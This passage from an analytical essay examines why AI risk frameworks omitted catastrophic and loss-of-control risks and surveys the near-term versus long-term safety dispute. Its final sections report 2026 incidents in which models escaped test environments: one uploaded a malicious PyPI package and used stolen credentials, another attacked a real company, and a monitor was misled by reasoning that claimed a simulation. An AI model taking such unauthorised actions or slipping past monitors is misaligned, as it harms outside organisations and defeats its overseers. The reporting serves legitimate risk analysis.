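ISO committees need consensus, and NIST limited its profile to risks with an "existing empirical evidence base". Both rules make it harder to include catastrophic risks, which experts dispute and which have no accident record.

People who wanted catastrophic risk in the framework admitted the difficulty. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, told NIST in 2021 that many developers would be poorly equipped to estimate the probability or consequences of rare events. He still recommended multiplying the two, counting harm to society among the consequences, so that an unlikely disaster could rank high. Where developers had no data, he thought they might do better to assess the factors that make a disaster more likely or worse. The electricity company from the earlier example could count the switches an AI system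 can reach, without having to forecast anything.

Catastrophic risk is hard to measure, but that can't be the whole reason it was left out. Fairness and transparency are also hard to measure, and NIST gave each its own section in its framework, even though it acknowledged that there was no consensus on reliable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness in general. The difference seems to be that biased and opaque systems had already hurt people, so people could agree that the problem existed without agreeing on how to measure it.

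The EU's lawmakers also show that a body with enough authority can include a risk before there is an agreed way to measure it. They put loss of control in the AI Act while researchers were still arguing about how to test for it, and left the details to the code of practice.

### Systems with one known use

Most drafters before 2022 were thinking of AI that did one job, and a list of what can go wrong with such a system rarely includes escape from human control. This is probably the best explanation for why the Commission's proposal left out catastrophic risk, and for much of the same omission in the OECD and ISO texts.

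The explanation does not account for why these texts contain so little about how large ordinary failures can be. The electricity company's switching system has one known use, and it could still black out a region. Baum's letter to NIST made the same point about critical infrastructure. The explanation also fails for texts written after 2023. NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile, and its AI Safety Institute wrote AI 800-1, specifically for more general models, yet both documents left out loss of control.

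### Deadlines and accidents

There are three plausible accounts of why the risks were left out. IEEE blamed timing for its missing chapter. The EU's experts argued about AGI until the last hour of their last meeting. NIST may have lost its passage on catastrophic risk while rewriting the text around it.

If accidents were the main cause, though, they should have removed other subjects about as often. IEEE did lose its chapter on extended reality, but none of the broad frameworks seems to have lost its material on privacy or bias this way. If NIST had deleted its section on bias in March 2022, many commenters would surely have protested. At least three groups protested about catastrophic risk, and NIST restored one sentence.

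So a passage may have disappeared by accident, but whether it came back depended on how many people wanted it and how much their opinions counted. Researchers have long disagreed about which AI risks deserve attention at all.

### The dispute over present and long-term harm

The argument over superintelligence was already bitter by 2016. Baum (2016) reported that many people in AI had reacted badly to talk of it, and quoted Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The AI researcher Andrew Ng had said he didn't worry about advanced AI for "the same reason I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars". A report from AI100, a long-running study based at Stanford, reassured readers that "unlike in the movies, there is no race of superhuman robots" on the way, as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We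 Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell argued the opposing view in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote that nobody accuses nuclear engineers of forgetting about cheap electricity when they analyse meltdowns. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In their view, the danger came from the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of using a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, and the system did not have to be malevolent.

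The Rutherford story is a good warning against confident dismissals, but it is weak evidence about AI, because many predicted technologies never arrived and few people tell stories about those.

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 restarted the argument, partly because it cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models whose authors included Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations", and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. A longer extract, in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023), associates the institute with "a vision of the future in which we become radically enhanced posthumans". Mitchell told Reuters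 that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

This dispute is partly about probability and partly about responsibility, because a warning that AI might escape control can draw attention away from the companies that choose to build and sell it. It is also about what counts as a disaster. A columnist for Fortune (2023) noted that a risk can be "societal scale" without killing everyone, and worried more that AI would slowly damage society's bonds as social media had. In November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris tried to cover everyone's concerns by calling for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", but her speech still based policy on the idea of "safe AI", according to *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023).

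### Attempts to reconcile the two sides

Baum (2018) suggested in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that the two factions shared an interest in AI and were divided along the wrong line. He proposed dividing people instead by whether they wanted to develop AI for intellectual reasons or for the benefit of society. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide between near-term and long-term concerns a mistake. They argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that today's policies and research directions could affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on immediate problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on the long term.

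Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and took the distinction apart. They found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different choices:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study current AI or much more advanced systems
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects or ones far in the future
- **Certainty:** whether to work on well-understood problems or more speculative ones
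- **Extremity:** whether to work on harms of any size or mainly on the largest

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the last two choices, certainty and extremity, were dividing people, because the most extreme harms tend to be the least certain. But the four choices don't always go together. For example, current AI could cause injustices that last for generations, and Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers were neglecting such cases because the cases belonged to neither camp.

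The regional blackout is another example. It involves a current system, an immediate effect, a fairly well-understood failure and an extreme result. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy still has no reason to leave such a blackout out of a risk framework, so the dispute between the camps does not justify omitting it.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Something close to this happened two years later, when the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute both wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. But the two sets of reasons led to different answers once the drafters of the code of practice had to choose which risks would be compulsory.

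In 2023, Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, criticised the technical approach to AI safety in the journal *Science*. In an extract on the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* page, they call the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate" and argue that only a "sociotechnical" approach can limit both current and potential dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means looking at an AI system together with the social systems around it. For the electricity company, it would mean asking about control-room staffing and who may overrule the software, as well as how the model behaves. They also observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

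That November, Lazar helped run a two-day workshop at Stanford that brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Disagreement over what counts as "safety" continued. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI counts, and finds that many safety researchers talk as if only work on catastrophes from future systems does. By the paper's definition, testing a hiring tool for bias and testing a model for deception belong to the same field.

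Most of these proposals before 2023 came from people at institutes that study long-term or catastrophic risk. That may be because they had more to gain, since most guidelines left out their subject while nearly all already covered bias and privacy.

### A small and well-funded group

Critics also object to who is on the long-term side and who funds it. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It suggested the network could crowd out other concerns and benefit leading AI companies with ties to it. Lazzaro (2023) described the influence as covert.

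According to Fortune (2025), the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt calculates that a few donors have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. She names Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, along with Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy strongly rejected the idea that it was promoting science-fiction scenarios of doom.

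Another criticism is about how the group forms its beliefs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found a close-knit community that had its own jargon, relied heavily on trust and reputation, and had a large influence on policy for its size. They warned of a possible monoculture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar point more gently, suggesting that these researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

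The cases in the table partly support this. Richard Mallah co-led IEEE's superintelligence committee and later spoke at a NIST workshop. Jaan Tallinn sat on the EU's expert group. Anthony Barrett of the Berkeley group used the Effective Altruism Forum to invite people working on AI safety to discuss their planned comments to NIST with him. This is not improper, and trade associations exist to do the same, but several letters asking for the same thing do not amount to several independent opinions.

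Up to 2022, people concerned about catastrophic risk lost most of the arguments about enterprise frameworks, so the charge that they had too much influence fits the later period better. Industry was far better represented in Brussels than civil society. The views of people in poorer countries may have counted least, since African and South American countries had produced none of the guidelines in the best-known survey.

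A group's narrowness is a good reason to discount its probability estimates, especially where members learned them from each other. But the group can still be right, so it is still worth looking for the risk.

### Whether the omission was reasonable at the time

Some leading AI researchers in the 2010s took the danger seriously. Dafoe and Russell cite a survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni ran a rival survey to show that experts weren't worried, but he asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. 67.5% of his respondents expected it to take more than 25 years.

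Neither survey is strong evidence, because "bad" covers much more than catastrophe and people who study AI have no special skill at predicting its effects on society. But the surveys do show that a drafter in 2019 could not honestly have reported a consensus in either direction.

On that evidence, the omission was reasonable for a bank's checklist on loan models, and for most guidance about a single product. It was less reasonable for texts that claimed to cover AI risk in general. The EU group's draft, which called the scenarios possibly very improbable but worth watching, described opinion at the time more accurately than the footnote that replaced it. NIST's decision to cut its passage in March 2022 is harder to defend, because general-purpose models were already on sale and the passage was only two sentences long.

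The case for leaving these risks out is weakest for the Generative AI Profile of 2024. By then, researchers had worked for years on problems visible in existing systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of this work to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of the five problems in that paper was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI's boat-racing program did this, and such failures met NIST's own rule about evidence.

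### The break-ins of 2026

Much more evidence arrived in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, which led to the Hugging Face break-in. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth incident, which had happened in January but went unnoticed until August.

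All four took place during hacking exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
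- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Its reasoning identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- **An internal research model** broke into outside systems and stopped once it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually kept going.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

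In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September. Researchers had edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they showed the same evidence to copies of the model without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing.

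The assessment also illustrates the risk of waiting for evidence. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises meant to teach the model to accept failure when a task has no legitimate solution. It had little evidence that the exercises helped and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Staff found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now considers that decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

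The decision was defensible on the evidence Anthropic had, which shows the problem with requiring evidence before acting on a risk. The company got better evidence partly because an incident occurred. That was a tolerable way to learn because the damage was limited, which would not be true in a catastrophe.

### What the break-ins show about catastrophe

The incidents remove one old reason for leaving misalignment out of a risk framework, which was the lack of documented cases. In runs of 10 to 34 hours, AI systems harmed real organisations by acting in ways their developer did not intend. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. That monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning referred to a simulation.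 When researchers hid the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products, and the safeguards for its Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. The incidents also do not meet the narrower definition of loss of control, because people could have ended the runs at any time if they had noticed.

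The configuration error is only a partial excuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it again took unauthorised actions.

In a simulated version of the exercise, newer models behaved better. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct in this test. The company produced the results itself, but it has agreed to an outside investigation by METR, with access to transcripts and staff.

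Sceptics can fairly object that a stolen database is still several steps away from the collapse of a society. A model would need far more access or ability, and people would have to be unable to stop it. The 2026 incidents are weak evidence of how likely those later steps are. But anyone who waits for evidence of the last step before preparing for it will always be too late, so it makes more sense to ask for evidence of the early steps, which now exists.

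Anthropic suggests that one cause is its use of simulations for many training environments, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. This matters outside AI laboratories, and the electricity company can act on it without taking a view on superintelligence. It can add to its risk register the possibility that an agent treats the live grid as a test, and then work out how much the agent could switch off before anyone noticed.
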